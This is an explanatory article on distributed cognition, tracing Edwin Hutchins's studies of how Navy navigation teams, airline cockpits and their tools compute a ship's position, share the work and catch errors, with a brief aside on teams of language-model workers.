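# Distributed cognition in navigation crews, cockpits and control rooms

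## What is distributed cognition, and why study it in crews?

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies remembering, calculating and deciding as the work of a whole system of people and tools. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it in the 1980s while observing navigation teams on US Navy ships. He and others have since applied it to airline cockpits and control rooms.

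A typical example is a crew working out the position of a helicopter transport ship, which Hutchins calls the *Palau*, as it passes through San Diego harbour. A sailor stands at a telescopic sight on each side of the ship. About every three minutes, on a signal over the intercom, they find three agreed landmarks and read the direction of each from a compass scale. They report the readings to a recorder on the bridge, who logs them and repeats them aloud for the plotter. The plotter sets each reading on a tool like a protractor and pencils a line on the chart. The three lines form a small triangle that marks the ship's position. Meanwhile, someone else measures the depth of the water. Up to ten people take part, and none of them is ever aware of everything going on, according to Keller and Bazerman (1996) in *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's book.

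Psychologists who study a single mind ask how it represents, transforms and stores information. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins argues that researchers can ask the same questions, with little change, of a crew together with its instruments. One practical advantage is that much of what happens inside a crew can be observed directly, while a psychologist has to infer what happens inside a person's head, usually from behavior under carefully arranged conditions. Aboard the *Palau*, the direction of a landmark is first a number on a scale, then a few words on the intercom, then an entry in a log, then a pencil line, and a visitor with a tape recorder and a view of the chart can follow it the whole way. Hutchins also makes the bolder claim, which philosophers dispute, that such a system can have cognitive properties of its own, beyond those of its members.

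### The terms

A *representation* is anything that stands for a fact needed for the task, such as the three spoken digits of a compass reading. The *medium* is the material that carries it, such as speech, paper, a dial or somebody's memory. *Propagation* is the passing of information from one medium to the next, usually with a change of form, as when the plotter turns spoken digits into a line. An *artifact* is a made object that forms part of the thinking, such as the chart.

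The change of form matters because it changes the mental work people do on the same fact. Seifert and Hutchins point out in *Learning from Error* that a reading may be no more than a string of three digits to the sailor at the sight, while the plotter has to recover the direction the digits stand for before drawing anything. The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing alongside Keller and Bazerman, took the theory's central idea to be that each new medium calls for different skills, and that a good arrangement keeps moving the information from one medium to another until the remaining work is easy.

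The same information can also be held in media that are much more or less stable. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins returned to old video from a Navy bridge and found that navigators choosing landmarks for the next position needed to picture the lines they would later draw. Sometimes they only looked at the chart and imagined a line. Sometimes they swept a finger through the air about half a metre above the chart, traced the line on the paper, or laid the plotting tool roughly in place. They drew the line in pencil last, and that version stayed on the chart.

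The *horizon of observation* is the part of the others' work that a team member can see or hear. An example from Seifert and Hutchins shows why it matters. At noon, with the ship due west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice navigator how much farther west they could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour, marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance and arrived at a point far out to sea. A more experienced man who was watching objected that a ship due back by 1600 could not keep going west until then. The right method is to set aside enough of the four hours to get home from the present position, and spend half of the remaining time going west. A ship already one hour out could go on for another hour and a half. The onlooker could correct the mistake because the novice was working on a chart in front of him. If the novice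 had done the sum silently, the onlooker could have questioned only the result.

### Hutchins and the fieldwork

Hutchins became interested in navigation teams while researching something else. His first fieldwork was in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, in 1975 and 1976 according to *Research*, a page from his laboratory. In November 1980 he was aboard a Navy ship to learn what its steam plant operators knew. After most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the navigation bridge for the last hours of the voyage, as the ship came in from the Pacific to Seattle. He wanted to see where the flurry of engine orders near the dock came from, and he admits that he also wanted fresh air. He wrote down every engine and helm order from when the engines first slowed until the crew secured them, 61 orders in 75 minutes. But Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that the navigation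 team was what really caught his attention.

Hutchins's project began in earnest in the summer of 1984, when he was a civilian scientist at the Navy Personnel Research and Development Center in San Diego. He had completed two successful projects there and had permission to study whatever he liked. He had navigated racing yachts for years, and the job gave him access to naval vessels. He planned to study how individuals think in their ordinary surroundings, and decided only after a first period at sea that he should explain how the work was spread across several people. The book came out in 1995. The names of the ship and its crew were changed, and the dialogue was transcribed from audio recordings.

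By then he had moved on to aircraft. *Aviation Research Projects*, his own summary of that work from 1989 onwards, lists joint studies with four major US airlines and five overseas airlines. NASA funded the studies until 2001, and Boeing funded them afterwards. In the first six years or so, he made over 100 flights as an observer in the cockpits of old and new airliners, on domestic and ocean routes. He was also a pilot, and he designed instruments and wrote procedures for flight decks, so he helped shape the kind of system he was describing.

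### What watching can show

Hutchins's method is called cognitive ethnography. Ethnography is the long, close observation of people in their own setting. The cognitive kind concentrates on events. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) say in *Distributed Cognition* that they want to know both what people know and how they use it. In practice, a researcher gets permission to be present, learns the trade well enough to follow it, and records people at work. The next stage is slow. The researcher transcribes the talk with its pauses and stresses, adds gestures and glances where there is video, and traces each piece of information from one medium to another. For the ship studies, Seifert and Hutchins took notes aboard several vessels during real operations, made long audio recordings on two of them, and used both audio and video on another.

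Observing crews at work reveals practices that nobody would have thought to ask about. For instance, airline pilots routinely display the weather radar's test pattern to remind themselves that a final fuel transfer is under way, a use the radar's designers did not intend. Hollan and colleagues say that only observation can discover such facts. That is a little strong, since a pilot might mention the practice in an interview, though this is unlikely.

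Observation is much weaker for establishing causes, as an example from Hollan and colleagues shows. Experienced navigators often report that they feel a compass bearing as a direction from their own body. To someone facing northeast, 135 degrees is off to the right. In some recorded cases, a navigator seemed to catch a wrong number because it felt wrong in this way. The recordings can't confirm that this was the reason, so Hollan and colleagues propose testing it in an experiment with expert navigators. The same difficulty affects larger claims. If a team works in a certain arrangement and seldom goes wrong, the arrangement may be the reason, but to know that, one would want to compare the team with a similar one that works differently. Observing a handful of ships also can't show how common any practice is across a navy.

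The research also has gaps. Airlines do not allow video recording in the cockpit during commercial flights, as *Light Jet Training for Corporate Aviation* explains, so researchers have analyzed pilots' gestures closely in flight simulators and, later, on business jets. Hutchins has accepted the criticism that his own book describes tools and social processes at length but contains almost nothing about the navigators as people with bodies.

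Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, insists that distributed cognition is a way of looking at all thinking, including what goes on among the neurons of one brain. He contrasts it with the philosophers' idea of the "extended mind", on which thinking sometimes reaches beyond the skull and sometimes does not. He writes that an outlook like his makes no empirical claims and that no set of experiments could prove or disprove it. If so, success in describing a ship's bridge in these terms is no evidence that the outlook is true. But the particular claims people make with its help can be right or wrong, for example that a certain way of posting information helps a crew to notice errors.

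### Across people, between people and objects, over time

Hollan and colleagues name three ways in which cognition is distributed, one of which is across the members of a group. For example, when both pilots listen to the air traffic control frequency, both can remember an instruction and either can correct the other. Hollan and colleagues regard social organisation as a kind of cognitive architecture because who reports to whom largely determines how information moves through a group.

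Cognition may also depend on coordination between people and objects. Hutchins (1999), in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, compares two ways of following an instruction to descend to a given altitude by a given point. In an older airliner such as the DC-10, the pilot divides the distance to the point by the ground speed to get the time available, then divides the height to be lost by that time. With 30 nautical miles to go at 300 knots, the pilot has six minutes, so losing 12,000 feet means descending at 2,000 feet a minute. Later Boeing cockpits have a moving map with a green arc that marks where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude if it carries on as it is. The pilot enters the altitude and adjusts the descent until the arc falls short of the point. The pilot no longer does any division, but the aircraft's computer doesn't solve the problem either,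 because only the pilot knows about the instruction and nothing in the computer links that altitude to that point. Hutchins concludes that the calculation takes place between the pilot, the display and the response of the aircraft. He had already argued in his book that such tools replace one task with another that calls for different abilities, rather than amplifying the abilities a person already has. Here, the pilot watches an arc instead of doing arithmetic.

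The third kind of distribution is over time, when the products of earlier work change the nature of later work. An airline crew looks up its landing speeds and marks them on the airspeed dials about 25 to 30 minutes before touchdown, when there is little else to do, then reads the marks during the busy final minutes. The interval can be far longer, as when a navigator picks a landmark off a chart and so relies on surveyors who may have died long ago. Hollan and colleagues describe culture as a process that accumulates partial solutions to recurring problems.

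### Why crews

All this might also be said of a family kitchen, but crews have some advantages for research. Their work has a definite result that is right or wrong, and they have to produce it. Latour remarks that shoppers who get stuck on a sum can give up, whereas a ship's navigators have to finish theirs. Crews also have written procedures, so an observer can tell when they depart from the routine. And on a ship, researchers can observe the same task done by one person and by a team. One person navigates alone in open water, but a team takes over near port, where Seifert and Hutchins note that the calculations may exceed what any individual can do.

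Crews are convenient to study because their work is orderly, but that order also limits how widely the findings apply. Bazerman observes that sailors fit themselves into narrow roles that others defined in advance, whereas most studies of schools and industry describe improvised collaboration. Findings from a ship's bridge may apply well to other work with fixed roles and frequent repetition, and less well to a committee.

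Distributed cognition also interests designers of artificial intelligence. A language model, a program that reads and writes text, can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its *context window*. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists this among the limits of a single model, and designers get around it by splitting a long task among many calls to a model, each with its own portion of the material. Each call is a *bounded-context worker*, a person or model that does one part of a task and sees only some of the information about the whole, as does the sailor at the telescopic sight. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes how every model in a team can pass its own checks while the joint result is still wrong, because the deciding facts are in different places and no one has them all. Some of the remedies resemble practices on a ship's bridge. In *AgentFugue*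 (2026), a model whose window is filling up writes a note of what it has established, tried and ruled out, which the other models can read. Most of this work takes its ideas from computer science, but *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) discusses the goal files and decision ledgers that people now keep for such models, and cites Hutchins on how artifacts and representations form part of the work.

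## How does a navigation team work out where the ship is?

Near land, the *Palau*'s navigators find their position with little more than a compass, a chart and some visible landmarks. A bearing is the direction of an object in degrees clockwise from north, so 000 is north and 090 is east. If a lighthouse bears 000 from the ship, the ship must be somewhere on a line running due south from the lighthouse. The plotter can draw this *line of position* on the chart. A bearing on a second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. This position is called a *fix*, and navigators normally add a third line as a check.

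Hutchins treats working out a ship's position as a computation that a team carries out by passing information from one medium to the next. Suppose the *Palau* is heading west for open water at 15 knots (nautical miles an hour). Three landmarks are each 2,000 yards away: a lighthouse on a bearing of 000°, a water tower on 060° and a chimney on 120°. The landmarks and figures are invented, but the procedure is the one Hutchins observed.

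### From the landmarks to the log

The cycle starts at the chart, where the plotter has already marked the ship's expected position at the time of the next fix. The plotter looks for three landmarks that will be visible from there in well-separated directions. The separation matters because every reading is slightly off. If a landmark is 2,000 yards away, an error of one degree shifts its line by 35 yards, which moves the fix by about 40 yards when two lines cross at 60 degrees and about 200 yards when they cross at 10 degrees.

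The sailors at the sights, called bearing takers, learn over the intercom which landmarks to use. A landmark's name is easier to send than its printed symbol but doesn't show what the landmark looks like, so the sailor has to work out, for example, which of the towers ashore is the water tower. In the symposium by Keller and Bazerman, Bazerman gives this matching of names to objects as an example of the thinking that still goes on inside a bearing taker's head.

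A spoken signal then sets the time for the readings. At 15 knots the ship covers more than eight yards a second, so readings spread over ten seconds come from places up to 83 yards apart. The signal lasts only a moment, but everyone on the circuit hears it at once. It can't make all the readings simultaneous, because two bearing takers have three landmarks to read, but some delays do more harm than others. The lighthouse is directly off the ship's right side, so its bearing changes by about 2.4 degrees in ten seconds, while the bearing of something dead ahead would hardly change. The sailor on that side should therefore read the lighthouse on the signal and the water tower afterwards.

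The telescopic sight is called an alidade, and it sits on a dial that repeats the reading of the ship's gyrocompass. In *How To Use The Telescopic Alidade*, a Navy manual tells the sailor to turn the sight until the object meets the crosshair, keep it level using a bubble, and read the true bearing from the inner scale. The sailor can see the scale and the landmark in the same eyepiece. The bearing is a three-digit number that the sailor can pass on by telephone, but it leaves out everything else in the view, including whether the crosshair was on the right tower. Rounding to the nearest degree also introduces an error of up to 17 yards at this distance, which nobody later in the chain can correct.

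Hutchins describes this step as a conversion from analogue to digital. Some mariners discussing his book in *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees*, a gCaptain forum thread, dislike the word "digital" for a number on a compass scale. One of them adds that a navigator in 1821 would probably have read the bearing in points, 32 to a circle. A bearing read to the nearest point could put the line almost 200 yards out at a distance of 2,000 yards, so the choice of scale matters a good deal.

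The bearing taker now has to report the number promptly without talking over anyone else. Speech reaches the bridge at once but leaves no record. The recorder writes the digits in the bearing log, next to the landmark and the time, and says them aloud. Both the plotter and the recorder can consult the written entry later.

The log also lets people work at different speeds. The readings arrive in a burst just after the signal, but the plotter needs longer to draw each line. If the team had only speech, either the bearing takers would have to remember their numbers until the plotter was ready, or the plotter would have to remember two bearings while drawing a third. With the log, the bearing takers can forget their readings and start looking for the next landmarks. The plotter can take the bearings in any convenient order, and another sailor can measure the depth of the water while the plotter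 works. An engineer would call the log a buffer, because it evens out the work within a cycle. It can't make up for a plotter who is too slow on average. Someone who took three and a half minutes over each fix would be a whole fix behind after six cycles, and a ship at 15 knots travels 1,500 yards between fixes.

Merchant ships often skip the step of writing the bearings down. According to *The American Practical Navigator*, the standard US manual, a civilian navigator must often take the bearings alone, and plots each one on the chart as it comes. There is no colleague to wait for, but if a line looks wrong, there is also no written number to compare it with. The navigator can't recover the number from the instrument either, because each new reading replaces the last, as *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of the ship study from the University of St Andrews, points out.

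### From the log to the chart

The plotter uses a hoey, a protractor with one swinging arm. To plot the water tower, the plotter sets the arm to 060, lines the protractor up with north on the chart, slides it until the edge of the arm passes through the tower's symbol, and draws along the edge, which turns the number back into a direction. Once the arm is set, the plotter no longer has to remember the bearing and can attend to the chart. The plotter also doesn't need to work out that the ship lies at 240 from the tower, because the line through the tower runs both ways.

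The chart is the first place where bearings from both sides of the ship are combined. The plotter can compare the fix with the coastline, the channel, earlier fixes and the printed depths. Comparing the measured depth with the printed one is useful because the instrument that measures depth doesn't depend on the compass. The pencil lines don't show who took each bearing or how good the view was.

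The plotter then draws a line from the new fix along the ship's course and marks off the distance the ship should travel before the next fix. At 15 knots, this is 1,500 yards in three minutes. The plotter uses the marked position to choose the next landmarks, so each fix helps set up the next. Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, notes that a naval crew keeps a plot of past and projected movements whenever the ship is neither tied up nor at anchor, sometimes for months. The simplest projection ignores wind and current. If the next fix falls to one side of the mark, the ship may have drifted or somebody may have made a mistake.

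The minimum that each person needs to know is surprisingly small:

| Person | Needs to know | Can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing taker | What the named landmarks look like, how to read the scale, when to speak | Where the ship is on the chart |
| Recorder | When the next fix is due and which landmarks the team is using | How to turn a bearing into a line |
| Plotter | Where the landmarks are on the chart, how to use the hoey, the ship's course and speed | What the landmarks look like from the side of the ship |
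| Depth reader | How and when to read the depth instrument | The bearings |
| Navigator | Where the dangers are and what a believable fix looks like | The individual readings, unless something seems wrong |

Most of the team know more than this, since many have done one another's jobs, but the table shows why no one has to solve the whole problem. UC San Diego's *Preparation for Reading Cognition in the Wild*, a guide for students, describes this as a difference in levels. Reading the alidade is the problem the bearing taker has to solve, but for someone studying the whole team it is a detail of how the ship finds its position.

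Hutchins watched only a few ships, but a reader in another gCaptain thread, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, says his account matches what they saw on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. The reader adds that another team, in the ship's combat information centre, plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup in case visibility suddenly fell.

### Why three lines

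Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter cannot tell from them alone whether one is wrong. If the recorder in the constructed example writes 070 for the water tower instead of 060, the lighthouse line still runs north and south through the ship's true position. The tower line crosses it about 370 yards too far north, and the plotter would mark the ship there.

The chimney line prevents this. It passes through the true position and meets the faulty tower line about 450 yards to the northwest. The three lines then enclose a triangle with sides of roughly 370, 420 and 450 yards, instead of nearly meeting at a point. An error in any of the three bearings makes the triangle larger, a check that Seifert and Hutchins describe as part of the plotting procedure itself. The plotter can therefore notice a bad bearing without setting out to look for mistakes.

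The plotter can't tell from the triangle alone which line is wrong, because the ship could be at any of its three corners. The middle is no safer a guess, since here it is about 240 yards from the true position. The plotter can compare the corners with the position projected from the last fix, or ask for the bearings again.

Small mistakes are harder to see. In this arrangement, rounding correct readings to whole degrees can produce a triangle with sides of up to about 60 yards. A one-degree error in reading the tower's bearing produces sides of about 40 yards, which nobody could distinguish from the effect of rounding. A two-degree error produces sides of about 80 yards, which might make someone suspect a mistake. The method is therefore much better at exposing a wrong digit than a slightly careless reading.

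An error that affects all three bearings can also mislead. If the compass reads five degrees too high, the lines form a triangle with sides of about 200 yards, and the ship is outside it, some 175 yards from the nearest side. *Instantaneous Position Plotter and Course Indicator* (1908) describes an older remedy for a ship and compass at rest. The navigator kept only the angles between the landmarks, which a constant compass error leaves unchanged, and set them on a three-armed protractor to find the position. He then compared that position with the original bearings to find the compass error. A constant compass error is particularly misleading when the ship and the three landmarks lie on the same circle, because the three lines still meet at a single point and the fix looks excellent even though it is in the wrong place.

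### Work done before the ship sailed

The plotter finds all these crossings by drawing. Calculating the 370 yards alone would take three trigonometric functions, a few multiplications and a subtraction, and the navigator would first need the coordinates of the lighthouse and the tower. Surveyors measured long ago where the landmarks stood in relation to one another, and chart makers placed them on paper so that an angle on the chart matches the angle in the harbour. A new plotter can use the chart without knowing how to survey.

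This is an example of precomputation, which means doing part of a calculation in advance and storing the result. Hutchins says that navigators inherit both partial results and the means of computation. The surveyed position of a lighthouse is a partial result, and the hoey, whose scale somebody has already divided into degrees, is a means of computation. Crews also precompute over shorter periods. Before anchoring, for example, a crew may mark the chart with the bearing at which to drop the anchor and the distances left to run, so that in the last few minutes they only have to compare each new fix with the marks.

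The work stored in a chart can go out of date. If a buoy has been moved since the chart was made, the chart shows it in the wrong place, and the crew can't repeat the survey to find out. *Navigation Processes*, a chapter of the same US manual, makes the navigator responsible for updating charts from the official notices to mariners. It also describes ships with smaller crews, where electronic charts and satellite positioning have taken over much of the work. On those ships, even the drawing is done in advance or by a machine. According to the manual, navigators should still check several sources against one another, because any one system can fail.

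### Several ways to find a speed

The same computation can make very different demands on the person doing it. Hutchins's favourite example is working out a ship's speed from two fixes that were taken three minutes apart and lie 1,500 yards apart on the chart.

To work out the speed of a ship that travels 1,500 yards in three minutes using pencil and paper, the navigator has to remember that speed is distance divided by time, and then convert the units. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so the distance is 0.75 miles, and three minutes is 0.05 hours. Dividing 0.75 by 0.05 gives 15 knots. A calculator does the divisions, but the navigator still has to decide what to divide by what. A tired navigator may multiply the two numbers or divide them the wrong way round, and neither method prevents these mistakes. Hutchins estimated that each method takes many tens of steps, counting every written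 symbol or key press.

A nomogram is a diagram with separate scales for distance, time and speed. The navigator lays a straight edge across the known distance and time and reads the speed where the edge crosses the third scale. A nautical slide rule does the same calculation with rotating dials. Both tools have the formula built into the layout of their scales, so the user can't combine the numbers incorrectly, though misreading one is still possible.

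The quickest way to work out the ship's speed is the three-minute rule. The navigator takes the distance covered in three minutes, in yards, and divides by 100 to get the speed in knots. If the ship covers 1,500 yards, the navigator can drop two zeros and get 15 knots. The rule works because an hour has twenty three-minute periods and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, and multiplying by 20 and dividing by 2,000 is the same as dividing by 100. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of the chapter in which Hutchins compares these methods, rightly calls the result rough. A nautical mile is nearer 2,025 yards, so the true speed in this example is about 14.8 knots, but the rule is accurate enough for most purposes on a bridge.

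The rule also depends on the rest of the team taking a fix every three minutes, so the timing signal supplies part of the calculation. If the interval slipped to four minutes and nobody noticed, a ship doing 15 knots would cover 2,000 yards and the plotter would calculate its speed as 20 knots.

In the blog post *Nautical Slide Rule*, a working ship's captain describes how these differences matter on the job (Kennebec Captain, 2009). He arrives on the bridge at three in the morning, before his first coffee, and has to check the speed needed to reach port on time. He trusts the slide rule because he can recheck the answer at a glance, whereas with a calculator he would have to do the sum again. If the ship's speed is changing, he can move the dial and see the whole range of results. He says the tool is rare on merchant ships, so most of his colleagues evidently manage without it. His experience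 fits Hutchins's analysis, but neither he nor Hutchins timed navigators using the different methods or counted their mistakes.

### Do the tools amplify the mind?

The claim that such tools change a person's task rather than amplify the person's abilities applies to the chart and the slide rule as much as to the green arc in a cockpit. In an encyclopedia entry on cognitive artifacts, Hutchins takes this argument from Cole and Griffin (1980). An amplifier makes a signal stronger without otherwise changing it. But a person who writes something down and reads it later is using different skills, such as writing, reading and knowing where to look, rather than a stronger memory.

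A chart seems to help a navigator by changing the task rather than by amplifying an ability. A plotter who finds a crossing with a pencil lines up an edge with a symbol, which people can do reliably with some practice, and doesn't need to do any trigonometry. Amplification does describe the result well, because a navigator with a chart can do things that the same navigator without one cannot. The tool doesn't have to do any calculating either. A slide rule is much less capable than a calculator, but it is easier for the navigator to use on this problem.

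Whether navigation tools "amplify" people's abilities may depend on what the word means. If it just means that a person can do more with the tool than without it, then the tools do amplify, and nothing Hutchins has observed counts against that. His account, that a tool gives people a different task, is more useful for predicting what happens when somebody changes the tools. A new instrument that only strengthened existing skills should lead to fewer of the same mistakes, while one that changes the task should lead to different mistakes. For example, when finding the ship's speed, a navigator with a pencil can choose the wrong formula, one with a slide rule can misread a scale, and one using the three-minute rule can fail to notice that four minutes have passed.

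## How does a navigation team catch its own mistakes?

The plotter can spot a bad bearing by the large triangle it makes on the chart, but teams also notice mistakes in other ways. When Seifert and Hutchins examined their notes and recordings from Navy ships, they found surprisingly high rates of error. All the teams still did their job satisfactorily because they detected and corrected nearly every error themselves.

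Seifert and Hutchins don't say how many errors there were, what share were misread bearings, or how many the plotter caught, in either their technical report or their 1989 conference paper. They could also include only errors that somebody recognised, at the time or on the recording. A one-degree misreading looks like ordinary rounding on the chart and would also go unnoticed on the tape. "Virtually all" can therefore apply only to mistakes that a person who knows navigation could spot.

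Researchers can keep a more systematic tally. In a study published by the Flight Safety Foundation, observers on 60 airline flights used a structured technique to record deviations in aircraft control, navigation, communication and planning, along with how the crews used checklists and monitored the flight. Nobody kept such a record on the ships. Seifert and Hutchins also watched navigators working alone, but they don't compare how many errors those navigators and the teams failed to catch. A team wouldn't necessarily catch more. According to *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, a team can attend to more cues and bring more kinds of expertise than any one member, but it can also fail in ways that individuals don't.

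Seifert and Hutchins argue that some error is inevitable in this kind of work. People get tired and distracted, and a navigation team has to train beginners while it works, to replace experienced members who leave. Sailors can learn to read a compass scale in school, but they generally learn to work with the rest of the team only by doing it. The psychologist Donald Norman had argued that designers should expect errors and make them easy to discover and undo. Seifert and Hutchins add that a good arrangement should use each error to make the next one less likely.

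### What it takes to notice an error

To catch an error, a person needs access to it, meaning they can see or hear the mistake or some sign of it. The novice who marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance did so on a chart, in front of a more experienced man. A sailor at the telescopic sight is much harder to check. Only one person can look through the eyepiece, so nobody else can see whether the crosshair is on the right tower.

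Someone who can see a colleague's work also needs some knowledge to catch a mistake in it. The man watching the novice knew that a ship due back at 1600 has to spend part of the afternoon returning. Sometimes an expectation about the result is enough. A plotter who has marked where the ship should be by now can doubt a fix half a mile from that mark without knowing what went wrong.

The checker also has to be attentive. Seifert and Hutchins found that team members caught many errors by watching the people around them, and that each person seemed to take responsibility for any part of the work they could help with. But people busy with their own jobs have less attention to spare, so a heavy workload may both cause more errors and leave fewer people free to notice them.

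A calculation with invented figures shows how a busier harbour could let more errors through. A team that takes three bearings every three minutes takes 60 an hour. Suppose it gets one in twenty wrong, and two people check each bearing. If each checker misses one error in five, independently of the other, a wrong bearing gets past both of them about once in eight hours. Now suppose the harbour becomes crowded, the errors double and each checker misses two in five. Almost one wrong bearing an hour gets through, eight times as many as before. The real increase could be larger, because the same burst of activity is likely to distract both checkers.

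Finally, catching an error requires a suitable perspective. The plotter, who works with directions, has a reason to notice a line running the wrong way across the harbour, while the sailor who read out the digits may not. Seifert and Hutchins conclude that people in different jobs tend to catch different kinds of error.

These four conditions come from watching ships, but interviews about flying have produced a similar list. ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, identified nine components of error detection, including a mental model of the flight, systematic scanning and cross-checking of other crew members. Two others, familiarity with one's colleagues and an expectation that errors will happen, don't appear separately among the four conditions, though both could affect what a checker knows and pays attention to.

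### Promotion along the path of the data

Navy navigators start with the simplest jobs, collecting readings, and later move on to processing them. Bearings pass through the team in the same order, from the sight to the chart. A sailor may start by taking bearings and later become the plotter, so a plotter who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it.

This experience helps with finding the cause of an error as well as noticing it. If the water tower's bearing is reported as 070 instead of 060, anyone who can plot may see that something is wrong. A former bearing taker may also remember how easy it is to count from the wrong mark on the scale or sight on the wrong tower, and can ask the sailor about either. Similarly, the man who corrected the novice's noon calculation might have recognised that the novice was solving a more familiar problem, how far the ship was from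 a given place, and could have started his explanation there.

Senior sailors also oversee and advise the people in junior jobs and take over the work when necessary, according to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*. AcaWiki notes that people on the bridge helped each other so often that the actual division of labour looked very little like the official one. Hutchins regards this overlap in knowledge as the reason a team can keep going when one member fails.

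Seifert and Hutchins point out that careers need not follow the same path as the data, and that nobody seems to have planned it. The Navy has to start beginners somewhere, and reading a scale is easier than plotting. That this career path helps the team catch mistakes appears to be a lucky by-product, which an organisation could lose by hiring people directly into the later jobs.

Experienced members of the team can also check newer ones much better than the reverse. A plotter can check a bearing taker, but a new bearing taker has never plotted and can't see the chart from the side of the ship. The plotter's mistakes must be caught by someone at least as experienced, or show up in the next fix. Rank adds to the difference. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a study guide to Hutchins's chapter on learning, notes his observation that computational dependencies in the team match social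 ones. The person who needs a correct bearing is therefore often senior to the one who supplies it, and can complain freely. A junior sailor probably finds it harder to question a senior one, although The Navigator's *Error Management* (2016), an article for ships' officers, describes teamwork as a potentially crucial part of correcting errors before they do harm.

Shared experience may also produce shared mistakes. If everyone aboard learned to call the wrong chimney by the name printed on the chart, a plotter promoted from the crew would be no more likely to notice the mistake. This would be a *common-cause error*, which several checkers make because they share a source, training or an assumption. Copies of one language model might make such errors too.

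### Work that other people can watch

Where people stand partly determines how much of the work they can watch. On the *Palau*, the navigation jobs were spread over four connected areas, close enough together for senior sailors to see or overhear a good deal. The bearing takers had a narrower horizon of observation because they worked outside, away from the chart, though they could follow the talk on the intercom.

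Whether a team catches a mistake also depends on its tools. Hutchins calls a tool "open" if other people can see how someone is using it. The chart is open, so when a plotter draws a line through the wrong symbol, a colleague at the table can see the symbol, the line and the position of the protractor, and perhaps stop the mistake before the plotter finishes. A colleague looking at a calculator sees only the answer, unless they were watching the keys. The bearing log is fairly open too, since anyone nearby can compare the latest entry with earlier ones for the same landmark.

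Replacing an open tool with an automatic one may therefore remove chances to catch errors, even if the automatic one makes fewer. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, argues that automating the bridge creates new ways for errors to arise and delays opportunities to detect and recover from them.

Novices learn from the same things that crew members use to check each other's work. When someone corrects a mistake aloud, everyone within earshot, including people who will do that job next year, can learn what was wrong and how to correct somebody. A beginner who catches a colleague's error gets practice in checking. Experienced navigators divide up the task so that newcomers can do something useful when they know almost nothing. Psychologists call it scaffolding when an expert does most of a job and prompts the novice through the simple parts.

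The teaching that comes with a correction can be poor. Seifert and Hutchins sometimes heard corrections that were only a complaint or an instruction to do better. The person who noticed the mistake had their own work to finish, and might not have had time to explain or a free channel to use. In a true apprenticeship, two people do one person's job, so one of them can teach, but everyone on the bridge has a separate job, and teaching takes time away from the next fix. Seifert and Hutchins give good reasons to expect that novices learn from being corrected, but they don't report whether particular sailors made fewer mistakes afterwards.

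### When a bearing is only three digits

Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers often behaved like "meter readers", simply reading the digits from the scale and reporting them. They knew what the team would do with the number but had little reason to think about it themselves, so they passed on errors that they could have recognised if they had thought about directions.

In the constructed example of the last section, the *Palau* is heading west and the water tower is off the right side, on a bearing of 060. Suppose the sailor on that side reports 160. When a ship is heading west, everything to its right is on a bearing between 270 and 090, passing through north, so a bearing of 160 is off the left side. The sailor, who is facing the tower, could tell that the number is impossible without looking at a chart or knowing where the ship is.

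The plotter would still catch this mistake, because the line would cross the lighthouse line almost 5,800 yards north of the ship, far beyond the lighthouse. But if the plotter asks for the tower again 30 seconds after the signal, the ship has moved about 250 yards and the correct bearing is now 063. Plotting that bearing with the two older ones would put the crossing with the lighthouse line about 125 yards off. The team would have to take the other bearings again too, or make do until the next fix. If the sailor had noticed the mistake at the sight, correcting it would have taken a few seconds.

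The instrument may encourage this behaviour. The compass display at the sight showed only part of the scale, so the sailor saw a few numbers around the reading but not where they lay in the full circle. Seifert and Hutchins suggested adding a display of all 360 degrees to give beginners some of the sense of direction that experienced navigators describe. With the whole circle in view, a sailor might notice that 160 is in the southern half while the tower is to the northeast.

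But a sailor who knows what bearing to expect may see that bearing on the scale. Suppose a current has pushed the ship 150 yards south of where the plotter expected it. The lighthouse still bears 000, but the tower is now on about 056 and the chimney on about 116, instead of 060 and 120. If both bearing takers know the expected numbers and each misreads the scale halfway towards them, they report 058 and 118. The three lines still form a small triangle, but it is about 70 yards from the ship. The plotter can't detect the error from the triangle's size, because both misreadings shift the lines towards the same wrong position. A sailor who reads the scale without thinking about what it should show at least doesn't have this bias.

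Seifert and Hutchins recognise this danger and treat the choice as a trade-off. The risk is probably small with the display they propose, because a picture of the whole circle can show that 160 is absurd but doesn't indicate whether to prefer 056 or 060. Telling the sailors exactly what to expect would be riskier. Seifert and Hutchins report no trial of the display, so its effect on either kind of error is unknown.

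### The price of checking

Some ships have an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations but watches how the others do them and considers whether the result matches what is outside the ship. Looking outside is valuable because a faulty compass introduces the same error into the work of everyone who relies on it. A buoy seen on the wrong side of the ship is evidence that doesn't come from the compass. Seifert and Hutchins compare the evaluator to the captain of a ship and the senior captain in an airliner, whose role is to monitor the task rather than perform it.

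Keeping the evaluator out of the work leaves the team with one fewer skilled worker. If the evaluator joined in, the team might make fewer errors, but it might also catch fewer of those it made. An evaluator who stands apart also tends to find errors later than someone checking each step as it happens. Which arrangement is better may depend on how busy the team is. When the plotter is falling behind, another worker could reduce mistakes and give everyone more time to notice what is happening around them. A team that is keeping up has less to gain from extra help and may benefit more from an independent observer.

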